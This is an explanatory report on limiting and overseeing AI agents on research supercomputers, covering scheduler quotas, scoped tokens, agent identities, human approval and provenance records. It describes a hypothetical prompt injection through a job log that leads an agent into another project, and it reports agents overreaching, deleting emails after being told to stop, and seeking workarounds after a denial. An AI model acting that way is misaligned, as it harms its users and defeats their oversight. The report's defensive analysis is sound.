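Ordinary facility limits are far too loose to act as a budget for an agent, because they have to leave room for the heaviest legitimate user. One University of Michigan cluster lets each user queue up to 5,000 jobs per project account and run a job for up to two weeks. On a machine with those limits, 5,000 of the agent's jobs would use 640,000 node-hours, more than six times the award. A single 64-node job that ran for two weeks would use 21,504. Some centres also have rules about conduct. For example, *Fair Usage of Shared Resources*, from the Swiss national centre CSCS, tells users not to submit hundreds of Slurm jobs and commands at the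 same time.

*Admin Hardening Options* suggests much tighter limits for a separate agent account: 10 running jobs, 20 submitted jobs, 64 processor cores and two GPUs. On most supercomputers, these would block even one 64-node job, but they would also block a large simulation that the user wanted. If the agent shares the chemist's account, any limit tight enough to contain it also restricts the chemist, which is one reason to give agents their own accounts.

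A budget of 2,000 node-hours suits an agent that is testing a workflow. If the production run needs 10,000, someone has to raise the budget, and that is a good time for the principal investigator to review the test results.

Slurm's limits are the best-established protection against an agent exceeding its computing budget, because the scheduler applies them to every job whether or not the model follows its instructions. The evidence for them comes from how Slurm works, not from trials with agents. The limits also don't separate useful jobs from useless ones, so an agent can waste 1,900 node-hours running jobs at the wrong temperature and still be within its budget.

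### Limits on login nodes

Slurm's limits don't apply to what an agent runs directly on a login node. Many facilities use Linux control groups (cgroups) there, which set a combined limit for a group of processes. NERSC uses them on Perlmutter to limit the total memory and processor time of each user's processes, so an agent can't get more of either by starting more processes. Discoverer also limits each user, and it lists AI coding agents among the workloads that don't belong on its login node.

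Limits vary widely between facilities. The Michigan cluster allows each user two cores and 4 GB of memory. Pitt CRCD's *Updates to Login Node Resource Limits* sets one core and 8 GB at the University of Pittsburgh, while USC CARC's *Process Limits on Login Nodes* sets four cores, 32 GB and 64 processes. The Claude Code session that reached 4.23 GB at Discoverer would have exceeded Michigan's memory limit, used about half of Pittsburgh's and stayed well within USC's.

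The smaller limits protect other users better but can lock out the agent's own user. Pitt CRCD warns that when a login node's limits are reached, users may be unable to log in until use falls. At USC, each terminal connection takes up two of the 64 processes a user is allowed, and a user who exceeds that limit may lose access or have a program aborted. A chemist whose agent has used up the limit might be unable to log in to stop it.

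The University of Utah uses a more gradual method. According to Utah CHPC's *2.1 General HPC Cluster Policies*, a program called Arbiter keeps a score for each user, which rises while their usage stays at or above certain thresholds. When the score gets high enough, Arbiter reduces the user's share of processor time and memory and emails them a list of the processes responsible and a graph of recent use. A short compilation can finish before the penalty starts. The email is useful when an agent is responsible, since its user may not know what it has been running.

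Limits on memory and processor time do little about huge file searches or frequent `squeue` commands, because these strain the file servers and the scheduler. Ross calls hard limits a blunt instrument that is painful to tune, although they apply to every agent and users can't opt out.

### Separating users from one another

A facility can also limit what any user's software can see or reach. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes how the MIT Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center does this. It observes that nearly every supercomputer user writes software, usually without much training in security. Making all of that code safe is hopeless, so the laboratory tries to make each user feel as if they had a machine to themselves. The same reasoning applies to code that an AI agent writes, though the paper isn't about agents.

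Users at the laboratory can't see one another's processes or jobs. Slurm runs only one user's jobs on a compute node at a time, and users can connect only to nodes where they have a job running. Programs can normally exchange data over the network only with programs the same user is running, although project groups can opt in to sharing.

The file rules would prevent some of the accidents that worry other facilities. Users can share files only through approved project groups, and each group has a data steward who decides who joins. The laboratory modified Linux so that an ordinary user can't open a file to everyone on the machine. An agent that loosened permissions to get a program working could therefore expose a file only to its project group. LUMI warns that other users on a node may be able to read code that an agent puts directly into a command, and hiding processes addresses that risk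 too.

Separation makes some legitimate work harder. Part of a node can sit idle when its user has no other job to fill it, and staff needed special tools to publish shared datasets and to see which user was overloading a machine. Prout and colleagues draw on long experience running such systems, not a controlled comparison. They report that hiding processes had already protected their machines from a Slurm vulnerability when it became public in 2020.

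All of this separates one user from another, so it does nothing to separate the chemist from an agent on the chemist's own account.

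## Should an agent have its own identity and permissions?

As long as the chemist and the agent share one account, the facility can't refuse the agent anything it would allow the chemist. To treat them differently, it has to give the agent separate access. It could issue a scoped token, which is a short-lived credential that works only for named actions on named resources, or create an account for the agent and make a named person responsible for it.

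### Three designs

| Design | What the facility can refuse | How to cut the agent off | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's full account | Only what it would refuse the user | Kill the agent's processes, or disable the account and lock the user out too | The user's name |
| A scoped token | Any action, project or machine that the token doesn't cover | Revoke the token | The token's number, plus the user's and agent's names if the facility includes them |
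| A separate identity | Anything outside the agent's own permissions and quotas | Disable the agent's account | The agent's name, with a link to the responsible person |

Letting the agent use the chemist's full account is the easiest option to set up, but strong login checks do little to limit what the agent can do. Oak Ridge's moderate-security systems use one-time login codes instead of ordinary passwords and SSH keys, according to OLCF's *Best Practices 2025* (2025), and an agent can't normally produce one. But once the chemist has logged in and started a harness, the agent can run commands in the same session. The code shows only that the chemist was present at login, so it doesn't establish whether the chemist or the agent chose a later command.

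Scientists wanted narrower credentials before they had AI agents. In *SciTokens*, Withers and Brown (2019) described tokens that carry only the permissions a workflow needs, to replace credentials that let a program impersonate its user. They worried about what a thief could do with a credential left on a remote machine. An agent that holds a credential may also do something its user didn't expect.

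A token can name both the user and the agent. In the method that *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes, the agent first obtains a token for the user. It then exchanges this at the sign-on service for a second token, to which the service adds the agent's name. Much simplified, the chemist's second token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "chemist",
  "act": { "sub": "melting-agent" },
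  "project": "chem042",
  "exp": "6 p.m. today"
}
```

Here `sub` is the person the request is for, `act` is the agent making it, and `exp` is when the token expires. The service signs the token, so the agent can't change the project without invalidating the signature. If the agent reused the chemist's own token, the record wouldn't show whether the chemist or the agent made the request. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that such impersonation destroys accountability, as do permanent keys with broad permissions.

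A separate identity makes most sense for an agent that outlasts a single task, such as one that monitors an instrument for months. Staff can give it a small storage quota and tight Slurm limits without restricting anyone else, but somebody has to remember to close the account when the project ends. An agent with its own account can still use a scoped token for each task.

### How a request passes through Oak Ridge's gateway

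The Oak Ridge facility, OLCF, has a gateway called the Secure Scientific Service Mesh (S3M), which outside programs can use to reach its computers. Skluzacek, Prentice and colleagues (2025), in *Secure API-Driven Research Automation to Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, say that it is for laboratory instruments, automated workflows and AI agents as well as people. A job from the chemist's agent would go through six steps:

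1. The chemist logs in to OLCF's web portal and selects the melting project. According to OLCF's *Get a Token*, the S3M option appears only on projects for which staff have enabled it.
2. The chemist creates a token and chooses its permissions and expiry date. OLCF's *API Reference* lists one permission for Slurm jobs and another for data-streaming services. A token can also be valid for one use only, or start working at a later date.
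3. The chemist puts the token where the harness can use it. OLCF's *Token Management* warns against including it in a command, because other users may be able to see it in the list of running processes.
4. The agent sends a job request with the token attached. S3M checks the user's identity, project membership and access to the machine, and rejects the request if any check fails. It also limits how often programs can send requests, according to *Enabling Seamless Transitions from Experimental to Production HPC for Interactive Workflows* (2025).
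5. S3M passes an accepted request to Slurm. The job runs under an account that belongs to the project, such as `chem042_auser`, and not under the chemist's account.
6. The chemist can revoke the token in the portal, or a program that holds the token can send a request to revoke it. This permanently disables the token but leaves the chemist's own login working.

Revoking the token stops new requests, but Slurm may still hold jobs that the agent already submitted, so the chemist should check for those and cancel them.

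Slurm's own record is less informative because every job that comes through S3M for the melting project runs under the project account, `chem042_auser`, whichever member's agent sent it. The example in OLCF's *Tokens* includes the token's project, its expiry date and a description that the user wrote, but has no field for the person or the agent. Each token has a unique number and S3M logs every request, so staff can probably trace a job back to the person who created the token. Users could help staff identify the agent by making a separate token for each agent and putting the agent's name in the description. Slurm would still treat two agents on the same project as one user, so either could probably cancel the other's jobs.

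OLCF's *Overview* describes S3M as an early release for testing only, and its token policy, dated 15 August 2025, is still a draft. But Oak Ridge researchers have used part of S3M in a real experiment. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 40-day study of how plants respond to nickel. One agent, on the Genesis Mission platform, answered biologists' questions, while another, on a Frontier login node, arranged the image analysis. The two agents exchanged messages through a service that S3M protects with tokens.

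The agent that talked to the biologists didn't need a Frontier account to answer questions from published data. This limited what it could do on Frontier if something it read misled it, although it could still send a bad plan to the agent there. Rosendo and colleagues found that the system replaced about twelve hours of manual analysis with queries that took seconds to minutes. That result covers the whole system and doesn't show whether the tokens would have contained a misbehaving agent. The study didn't test S3M's job requests either, because the agent on Frontier started its jobs through a separate software library.

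The other measurements concern speed. *From Edge to HPC* (2025) compared three ways to stream data into Oak Ridge's systems, using simulated workloads. One was a managed service the researchers set up through S3M with a token, according to slides on the site of SCinet, the network team for the SC supercomputing conference. The study found that this service was easier to deploy and scaled better to many users, but it had significant overhead, and a direct connection was faster. The overhead probably comes mostly from the longer route the data takes rather than from checking the token. Neither study measured how reliably S3M refuses requests it should refuse.

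### An agent assigned to one of two projects

Suppose the chemist also belongs to a battery project, `batt017`, which holds an industrial partner's unpublished data. The chemist assigns an agent to the melting project. A job log there contains planted instructions for the agent to read the battery data and charge a job to `batt017`.

If the agent uses the chemist's full account, both actions will work, because the chemist is allowed to do both. Li uses this case to define a hijacked authorized agent.

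Argonne's programming interface wouldn't do much better. Its tokens represent the user, and each job request names the project to charge. The agent could request a list of the chemist's projects, find `batt017` and put it in the job request. The tokens last 48 hours, and the software can renew them for up to seven days before the user has to log in again. This limits how long an agent can keep charging the wrong project, but doesn't stop it from doing so.

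An S3M token for the melting project should block both actions. A request to use the battery project would fail the membership check, and `chem042_auser` should have no access to the battery project's private files. The agent could still read anything the battery project had put in the directory open to all Frontier users. Clemson University has a similar restriction for research groups that own nodes on its cluster. Each group's token works with only one Slurm account, and there are separate permissions for viewing jobs and for submitting or cancelling them.

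A separate identity will also protect the battery project if staff add the agent's account only to the melting project. If they copy all of the chemist's project memberships to that account, the agent can still reach everything it could before.

The token only restricts requests that go through the gateway. An agent on a login node under the chemist's account could ignore the token and open the battery files with an ordinary command. The token therefore limits the agent only if the agent runs somewhere without the chemist's login, such as a container that holds only the token. *AI Identity* describes a stricter arrangement in which a separate program keeps the credential and the agent gets only a reference to it. Planted text then can't make the agent reveal the credential, because the agent never has it.

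Even an ideal project token covers much more than the agent's task. The agent could still submit a job that deletes a colleague's results on melting or wastes the project's computing hours. Li argues for "task-scoped authority", in which the software running the agent distinguishes what the current task requires from everything the account can reach. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, credentials limited to the task let no harmful requests through, which supports this approach, but each task had a precise specification.

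### One sign-on for several laboratories

S3M covers only Oak Ridge. American Science Cloud's *Federated ID / SSO* describes a sign-on service that lets people use their home institution's login across the cloud's services. In January 2026 the service accepted accounts from Oak Ridge's facility and from ESnet, the Department of Energy's research network. American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* now also lists Argonne, Berkeley and SLAC, and directs users from several other national laboratories to a Department of Energy login. Researchers from elsewhere can apply for a separate account. As at the facilities, users get access to computing by belonging to a project.

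This gives the laboratories a common way to identify the chemist and the chemist's projects. It doesn't by itself identify which agent is acting or define what that agent may do. Even the common login was an administrative challenge as well as a technical one, Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge told FedScoop.

The chemist could sign in at home and authorise an agent once to run jobs for the melting project at both Oak Ridge and NERSC. The cloud would issue a token that names the chemist, the agent, the project and both sites. The agent would send the token with a job request in the common format that the cloud's sites are adopting. Each site would verify the token's signature, find the matching local project and apply its own rules before submitting the job.

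The sites have to agree beforehand to trust the same issuer, because OAuth, the most widely used standard for such tokens, gives one organisation no other way to verify another's tokens (*AIP*, 2026). The American Science Cloud can provide that agreement, and there is some evidence that this works. In January, it presented data transfers between NERSC and Oak Ridge that used tokens from its own programming interface, but it didn't present an agent that used one token to run jobs at both sites (American Science Cloud, 2026).

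A token that works at several laboratories is also harder to cancel. A site that checks only the token's signature will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. To reduce this risk, sites could check every request with the issuer, or the issuer could make tokens very short-lived. NERSC's access tokens last about ten minutes, but a program can hold a longer-lived private key and use it to get new tokens, and NERSC shows users how to automate this. To stop such an agent permanently, staff would have to cancel both the key and the current token.

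Differences between facilities also limit how narrow a shared permission can be. Permission to "submit jobs for the melting project" closely matches an S3M token, but an Argonne token covers all of the chemist's projects, so the permission would be broader there unless Argonne added a project check.

### Registered workflows

A facility could also limit agents to approved workflows. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (Panta, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for GlueX, a nuclear physics experiment at Jefferson Lab in Virginia. Each workflow open to agents would have an owner with scientific authority over it, a fixed software version, defined inputs and outputs, and limits on its settings. An agent could request a workflow and follow its progress, but ordinary program code would check the request.

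If the chemist's group registered its melting simulation this way, the owner might allow temperatures from 200 to 400 kelvin, two nodes and three hours per run. The agent could still choose 280, 300 and 320 kelvin. It couldn't name the battery project or supply a different program, because the request would have no field for either.

Panta and colleagues would let agents search widely among the data and documents their users may see, but would restrict changes much more tightly. An agent could propose a correction to a record, for example, but normally could not approve a calibration or delete managed data. Any credential for making changes would be short-lived and would identify both the person and the agent.

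GlueX's current simulation system is far from what is proposed. It submits work through individual users' accounts and passes setup instructions as shell commands in a free-text comment field. Registering the system as it stands would achieve little, since an agent could put almost any command in the comment. Jefferson Lab is building some of the data catalogue that the proposal relies on, but Panta and colleagues only outline the controls on agents and don't test them.

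### Where narrower permissions fall short

Registered workflows suit work that a group repeats, but a lot of research is exploratory. A question may lead from the melting project into the battery project, which the agent's token for the melting project doesn't cover. The chemist can issue another token, but people who have to do this several times a day will probably start asking for the broadest one available. Project boundaries are a reasonable default for a token's limits, since facilities already maintain them and a request to cross one is easy to recognise.

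Many tokens also grant more access than they appear to, since permission to submit jobs usually lets the holder run any program. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, standardise only coarse permissions. Finer control comes from separate research proposals.

Some harmful actions consist of steps that are each acceptable. An agent may have good reason to read unpublished results and to send messages to a collaborator at another university, but not to send that collaborator the results. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the usual token standards don't restrict combinations of permitted actions or take account of what an agent has already done.

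The same paper warns that recording who delegated to whom doesn't reduce what each agent can do. If the chemist's agent starts a second agent to plot the results and gives it its own token, the plotting agent can submit jobs too. Under OAuth, only the service that issues a token can narrow its permissions. *AIP* describes an alternative called a macaroon, a token to which the holder can add restrictions before passing it on.

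Existing rules tie accounts to named people, so they may not allow an agent to have its own identity. OLCF's draft token policy allows only project members with valid accounts to use a project's tokens. Read literally, this could exclude agents, although Oak Ridge built S3M partly for them. The policy also makes the person who created a token responsible for its use. OLCF probably means to exclude only people without accounts, but it would help to state this in the final version.

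A facility could get around this problem by modeling agent accounts on the project accounts behind S3M, while still banning users from sharing their own accounts. A project account such as `chem042_auser` doesn't represent a person, and project members can use it only through tokens that a named person has created. For a single task, a scoped token is probably enough. An agent that runs continuously or serves a whole group has a stronger case for its own account, because no single member's login represents it well.

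### Standards for agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on agent identity and permissions in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper was written for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify and authorise agents, audit what they do, make sure nobody can later deny an action, and limit prompt injection.

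The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which describes a demonstration project as planned. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* calls the project only "potential". The centre has published a summary of the comments and still accepts new ones, but has not yet produced a draft project description. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, is the second post in a NIST blog series on the subject. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, but these are not specific to agents.

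The main technical gap is in tracing a request through a chain of agents back to the person who started it. In April, *AI Identity* reported that no production-ready standard let every service along the chain do this. Researchers disagree about how much the existing token exchange standard can do. *AIP* states that an exchange leaves no record of the original authorisation, whereas *Bounded Agents* and *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* describe tokens that list each agent in turn. The standard allows such a list, but a token contains one only if the issuing service includes it. The national laboratories could agree to require the list without waiting for NIST.

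## When should a person have to approve an agent's actions?

Even a token that covers only the melting project lets the chemist's agent submit a pointless 64-node job. An obvious safeguard is to make the chemist approve the agent's actions, and most facility rules rely on this to some degree. It works only if the chemist notices a bad request, and studies from 2026 suggest that people often don't. Approval is probably most useful for a few decisions that a person can judge, such as how many node-hours a set of simulations may use.

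### What the person approves

The chemist could approve every command. They might then catch a wrong path in a delete command before it runs, but an agent debugging a simulation may make hundreds of requests in a session.

Approving a plan, such as "run at 280, 300 and 320 kelvin on two nodes each, then plot the results", takes one decision on a subject the chemist understands. But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a person who sees only the high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a command, such as a request for 200 nodes instead of two. The plan itself may also be plausible but wrong. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, some participants didn't notice that the itinerary an agent chose conflicted with the task's requirements.

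The agent could instead ask only before steps that use a lot of computing time or are hard to undo. Someone has to define those steps beforehand, and an agent can keep each job below the limit and still use a lot of time in total. If the chemist has to approve any job over 10 node-hours, the agent can use 900 node-hours on a hundred 9-node-hour jobs without asking.

The chemist could also let the agent work and keep the power to stop it. Typing "stop" isn't enough, because the model may not obey. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how an agent began deleting a safety researcher's emails despite an instruction to confirm first, and carried on when told to stop. A stop control therefore has to work outside the model, and it has to take effect before an irreversible action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*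 describes a request that arrives after such an action as "notification rather than control".

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the inattention that NERSC expects from users who get too many requests. Anthropic later measured this inattention, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

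An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than a chemist with real files because none of their own work was at risk. But the drop from 17% to 5% is hard to explain without fatigue, and Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts. Those users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to commands.

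On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Commands that look safe now run without a prompt unless the user has chosen otherwise. A chemist at Arizona who accepted this default could break the university's rule that users must explicitly approve each command. Auto mode checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, but a valid job set to the wrong temperature doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

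Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Yan's experiment had only 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action still allowed about 40% of those seven. The one they allowed most often was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people let through. The participants had no professional software background and were supervising errands, but researchers could make the same mistake, because an unrequested action often looks helpful.

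Another group in the experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that reviewed each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

Many professional developers also approve some agent actions without close review, even if they review code carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 professional developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands, without close review. Among less careful code reviewers, 67% said the same, and the difference was not statistically significant.

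### Why a job script is hard to judge

When an agent asks to submit a job, the approval prompt may show a chemist only `sbatch melt_320K.sh`. Approving this routine-looking script authorises whatever it contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that the prompt showed a command but not its effects in 31 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files.

A reviewer who opens the job script can see the project, the number of nodes and the time limit. But the line that starts the simulation only names a program and perhaps an input file, so the reviewer won't see a mistake in either. Slurm saves a copy of the script at submission, but the job normally reads its program and input files when it starts, so the agent could change them while the job is queued. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an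 action may not be in the action itself.

Giving people more to read may not help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people who checked the work of a web-browsing agent. With the ordinary step-by-step display, participants missed small errors that changed the answer. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

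*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a specific fault. A simulation that runs at the wrong temperature but finishes normally has this kind of defect.

A better prompt could state the predicted charge and show the chemist what had changed since the last script that worked, for example "9 node-hours; only the temperature differs". Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected such line-by-line changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. The survey can't show that this habit made them more careful, but the new prompt would be easy to try.

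### Four levels of autonomy

In slides from July 2026, the Genesis Mission's working meeting on agents recommended matching an agent's autonomy to the risk of its task and to evidence of its reliability. It proposed four levels, each with minimum controls. These recommendations are not policy. The examples in the last column do not come from the meeting.

| Level | Minimum controls | Example on a supercomputer |
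|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploratory analysis | Logging, a cost cap, a list of permitted tools; human review is optional | The agent reads the log of the failed run at 320 kelvin and suggests a cause |
| 2. Supervised workflow | Review of the plan, checkpoints, saved state, approval for costly steps | The agent runs the melting simulations and uses the results to propose further temperatures |
| 3. Validated repeatable workflow | A fixed graph of steps, fixed software versions, regression tests, signed files | Every night, the agent runs the group's tested melting-point workflow on new compounds |
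| 4. Facility or safety-relevant work | A deterministic protocol, the fewest permissions possible, independent telemetry, a kill switch | The agent starts simulations that occupy a third of Frontier |

Regression tests rerun old cases to check that the answers haven't changed. A deterministic protocol takes the same steps given the same inputs, which leaves the model little to decide.

The numbering is slightly misleading, because a higher level doesn't always mean more freedom. Level 4 covers the riskiest work and has some of the tightest controls, but the minimum controls for Levels 3 and 4 don't include human approval. A facility should probably add approval for any job that could use up a project's award in a weekend, since a kill switch helps only if someone notices the problem.

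The meeting advised using the lowest level that delivers the scientific value and raising it only when logs, evaluation and experience support the change, but didn't specify how much evidence is enough. The Department of Energy's guidance for Genesis teams recommends a read-only first task, followed by one small change with named files, permitted commands and tests. If the agent behaves unexpectedly, the team should stop it, preserve the logs and reduce its permissions before trying again.

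### Two working systems

PegasusAI Studio is a web service in which agents build and run scientific workflows, which are sets of jobs linked by their inputs and outputs. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three settings. In "assist", the agent only proposes changes. In "approve", the default, it can edit files in the user's project without asking but must ask before it writes elsewhere in the home directory. In "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The developers have not moved any class of action to autopilot, and every workflow submission needs approval, even when the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

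In one case, an agent helped reconstruct the first image of a black hole from telescope data. After two runs failed, the agent traced the failures to missing software containers and rebuilt the containers with the user's approval. The third run completed all 55 jobs, less than an hour after the first failure. The case shows that an agent can make useful repairs even when a person must approve its submissions. It can't show how often the approval step catches mistakes, because Thareja and colleagues chose the cases themselves and the system's users have mostly been its developers and their collaborators.

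One approval can also cover a lot of work. A gravitational-wave workflow in Studio ran 350 jobs, so approving a submission there is more like approving a plan than a single command. Users can interrupt the agent's reply, but the paper doesn't describe an emergency stop for running jobs. A user would have to cancel those through the scheduler.

A system at the University of Toronto gives the agent more freedom within stricter limits. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chose which of 28 chemical samples a real instrument would measure next. A researcher approved the objective, the method, the permitted samples and a maximum number of measurements, then switched the agent on in a separate step. After that, the agent needed no approval for individual measurements. During the longest gap between the researcher's messages, almost eight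 and a half hours, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

The agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. One was an attempt to start a measurement before the researcher had enabled the agent. The others were mostly duplicates or requests for an instrument that was busy. No submission used an unapproved method or exceeded the measurement limit. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the agent rarely tested its limits.

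About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and for the limit to be raised from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly into the campaign's record, bypassing the intended approval step. A supercomputing facility that approves budgets this way will need a way to approve increases, because researchers often find partway through that they need more runs.

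Nobody used the emergency stop or the ordinary stop button during the campaign, so there is no evidence of how well either works in practice. The emergency stop is designed to block new measurements but let the current one finish. Letting it finish matters little when a measurement takes minutes, but a 64-node job with two hours left would use another 128 node-hours. A stop control on a supercomputer should therefore also cancel the agent's running and queued jobs, which revoking its token may not do. The control also has to stop the harness, or the agent may resubmit the jobs.

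### Ban unattended work, or let agents earn it?

Arizona's ban on unattended agent workflows helps even when users approve commands without reading them carefully. An agent that needs a click for each command can't work faster than its user clicks, and it stops when the user goes home. This would prevent most of the loss from an agent that submits useless jobs all weekend.

But if the ban is meant to make a person judge each command, the studies give little reason to think it works. The ban also prevents work that a facility could make fairly safe, such as rerunning a tested simulation within a small budget. And a refusal may not stop the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for another route after a user denies a request, so a chemist who rejects one 64-node job might next be asked to approve several smaller ones.

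Where technical limits already contain the damage an agent can do, it seems better to grant autonomy for one kind of action at a time. A person would still have to approve a new plan, a larger budget, deletions outside the agent's workspace and any transfer of unpublished data. These requests would be rare enough for reviewers to read each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that a system that requests approval five times may be safer than one that requests it three hundred times.

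### What should count as a record of success

A long list of approvals is poor evidence that an agent is reliable, because people may have approved out of habit. The record should show whether the result passed an independent check, whether resource use matched the estimate and whether a person had to correct anything. PegasusAI Studio collects part of this information. After a failed workflow, it records whether the user asked the agent for help and how the next run ended, then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. Thareja and colleagues had no feedback data to report yet.

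The number of successes matters too. If an agent fails with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of 20 straight successes, so 20 good runs don't rule out a fairly unreliable agent. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. That might be enough for resubmitting jobs capped at 10 node-hours, where one failure wastes little computing time, but it wouldn't be enough for deleting shared files that have no backup.

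Even 300 successes are little evidence of how an agent will handle situations that never came up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and concludes that people need to supervise agents as they run. A facility could gather better evidence by deliberately adding faults, such as a misleading log or an exhausted budget, and checking whether the agent stops.

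Changing the model weakens the record further. Thareja and colleagues warn that their results depend on the agent, model and version, and Liu and colleagues tested only Claude Opus 5. A newer model may be more capable and still take shortcuts that the old one didn't. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, treats an agent's ability as an upper limit on its permitted autonomy, and the organisation can raise or lower that autonomy separately. Under that approach, a better model wouldn't automatically get more autonomy, and a replacement could start a level lower until it had been through the same tests.

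Requalifying a new model needn't take months. Liu and colleagues replaced their instrument with a simulator that returned stored measurements, and ran the agent through 23 campaigns without repeating any chemistry. A computing group could do the same with old job scripts, logs and results, testing each new model on the cases its predecessor handled or got wrong. Groups that use a company's model would have to repeat the tests whenever the company replaces that model. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own nodes can choose when to change versions.

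## How can a result produced by an agent be traced and checked?

Suppose the chemist's paper includes the agent's plot of how much of a crystal had melted at 280, 300 and 320 kelvin, and a reviewer asks where the value at 300 kelvin came from. A chemist who had written the scripts could probably answer from memory, but this one only typed a one-sentence request and approved a few prompts, so the answer has to come from records.

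A result's provenance is the record of the data, code, settings and decisions behind it. A reviewer may want to know what ran, why the agent chose to run it, or whether the value is right. Good software can record nearly everything about what ran. It can also save what the model wrote about its choices, but that is weaker evidence of why it made them. Somebody has to check separately whether the value is right, because that is a question about chemistry.

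### The W3C model and its extension to AI agents

Many provenance systems build on PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV has three basic types. An entity is a piece of data, such as an input file. An activity is a process, such as a simulation run. An agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity, so in PROV's terms the chemist is an agent too.

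Standard links connect the three. A simulation "used" an input file, an output file "was generated by" the simulation, and the simulation "was associated with" the chemist. A reviewer can follow these links back from a plot to the files and processes behind it, or forward from a faulty file to every result it may have affected.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV with specific types for prompts and model responses, which plain PROV lacks. It treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and each tool call or language model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a named model and generates a response. The model's entry includes its provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. If a tool relied on the model's response, a "was informed by" link connects the tool call to the model call.

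Souza and colleagues developed this tracing method for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. After each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several control options, another program scores the options, and an agent picks one. That choice influences the next layer, so one bad decision can damage the rest of the part. If the agent misjudges layer 2, a user can find the prompt and response behind that decision, then list the later layers it affected.

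They showed five such queries on an imitation of the printer's workflow, because the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished. The demonstration shows that one graph can hold both agent decisions and ordinary computing steps, but it doesn't measure how often the graph would be complete in daily use.

### How Flowcept collects the records

Flowcept, an open-source program from Oak Ridge, collects the records. A developer adds a one-line marker to each function or tool worth recording and wraps the calls to the language model. Flowcept can also monitor some common software without changes to the user's code. It holds records in memory and sends them in batches to a separate service, so the simulation doesn't have to wait for a database.

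*LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a record from Frontier that shows how detailed such a record can be. The task calculated the energy needed to break one carbon–hydrogen bond in ethanol. Its record lists the energies and molecular fragments the task used, the energies it produced, the compute node, the processor load, and start and end times 0.057 seconds apart. The status is "finished", which means only that the task ended normally.

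Collecting all this slows the work very little. *Towards Lightweight Data Integration using Multi-workflow Provenance and Data Observability*, a 2023 paper on Flowcept's original design, reports tests on Summit, an earlier Oak Ridge supercomputer. The test tasks only slept, for 1 or 30 seconds each. The overhead was near zero in most cases and reached 1.7% in the hardest, which ran 100,000 one-second tasks on 1,680 processor cores.

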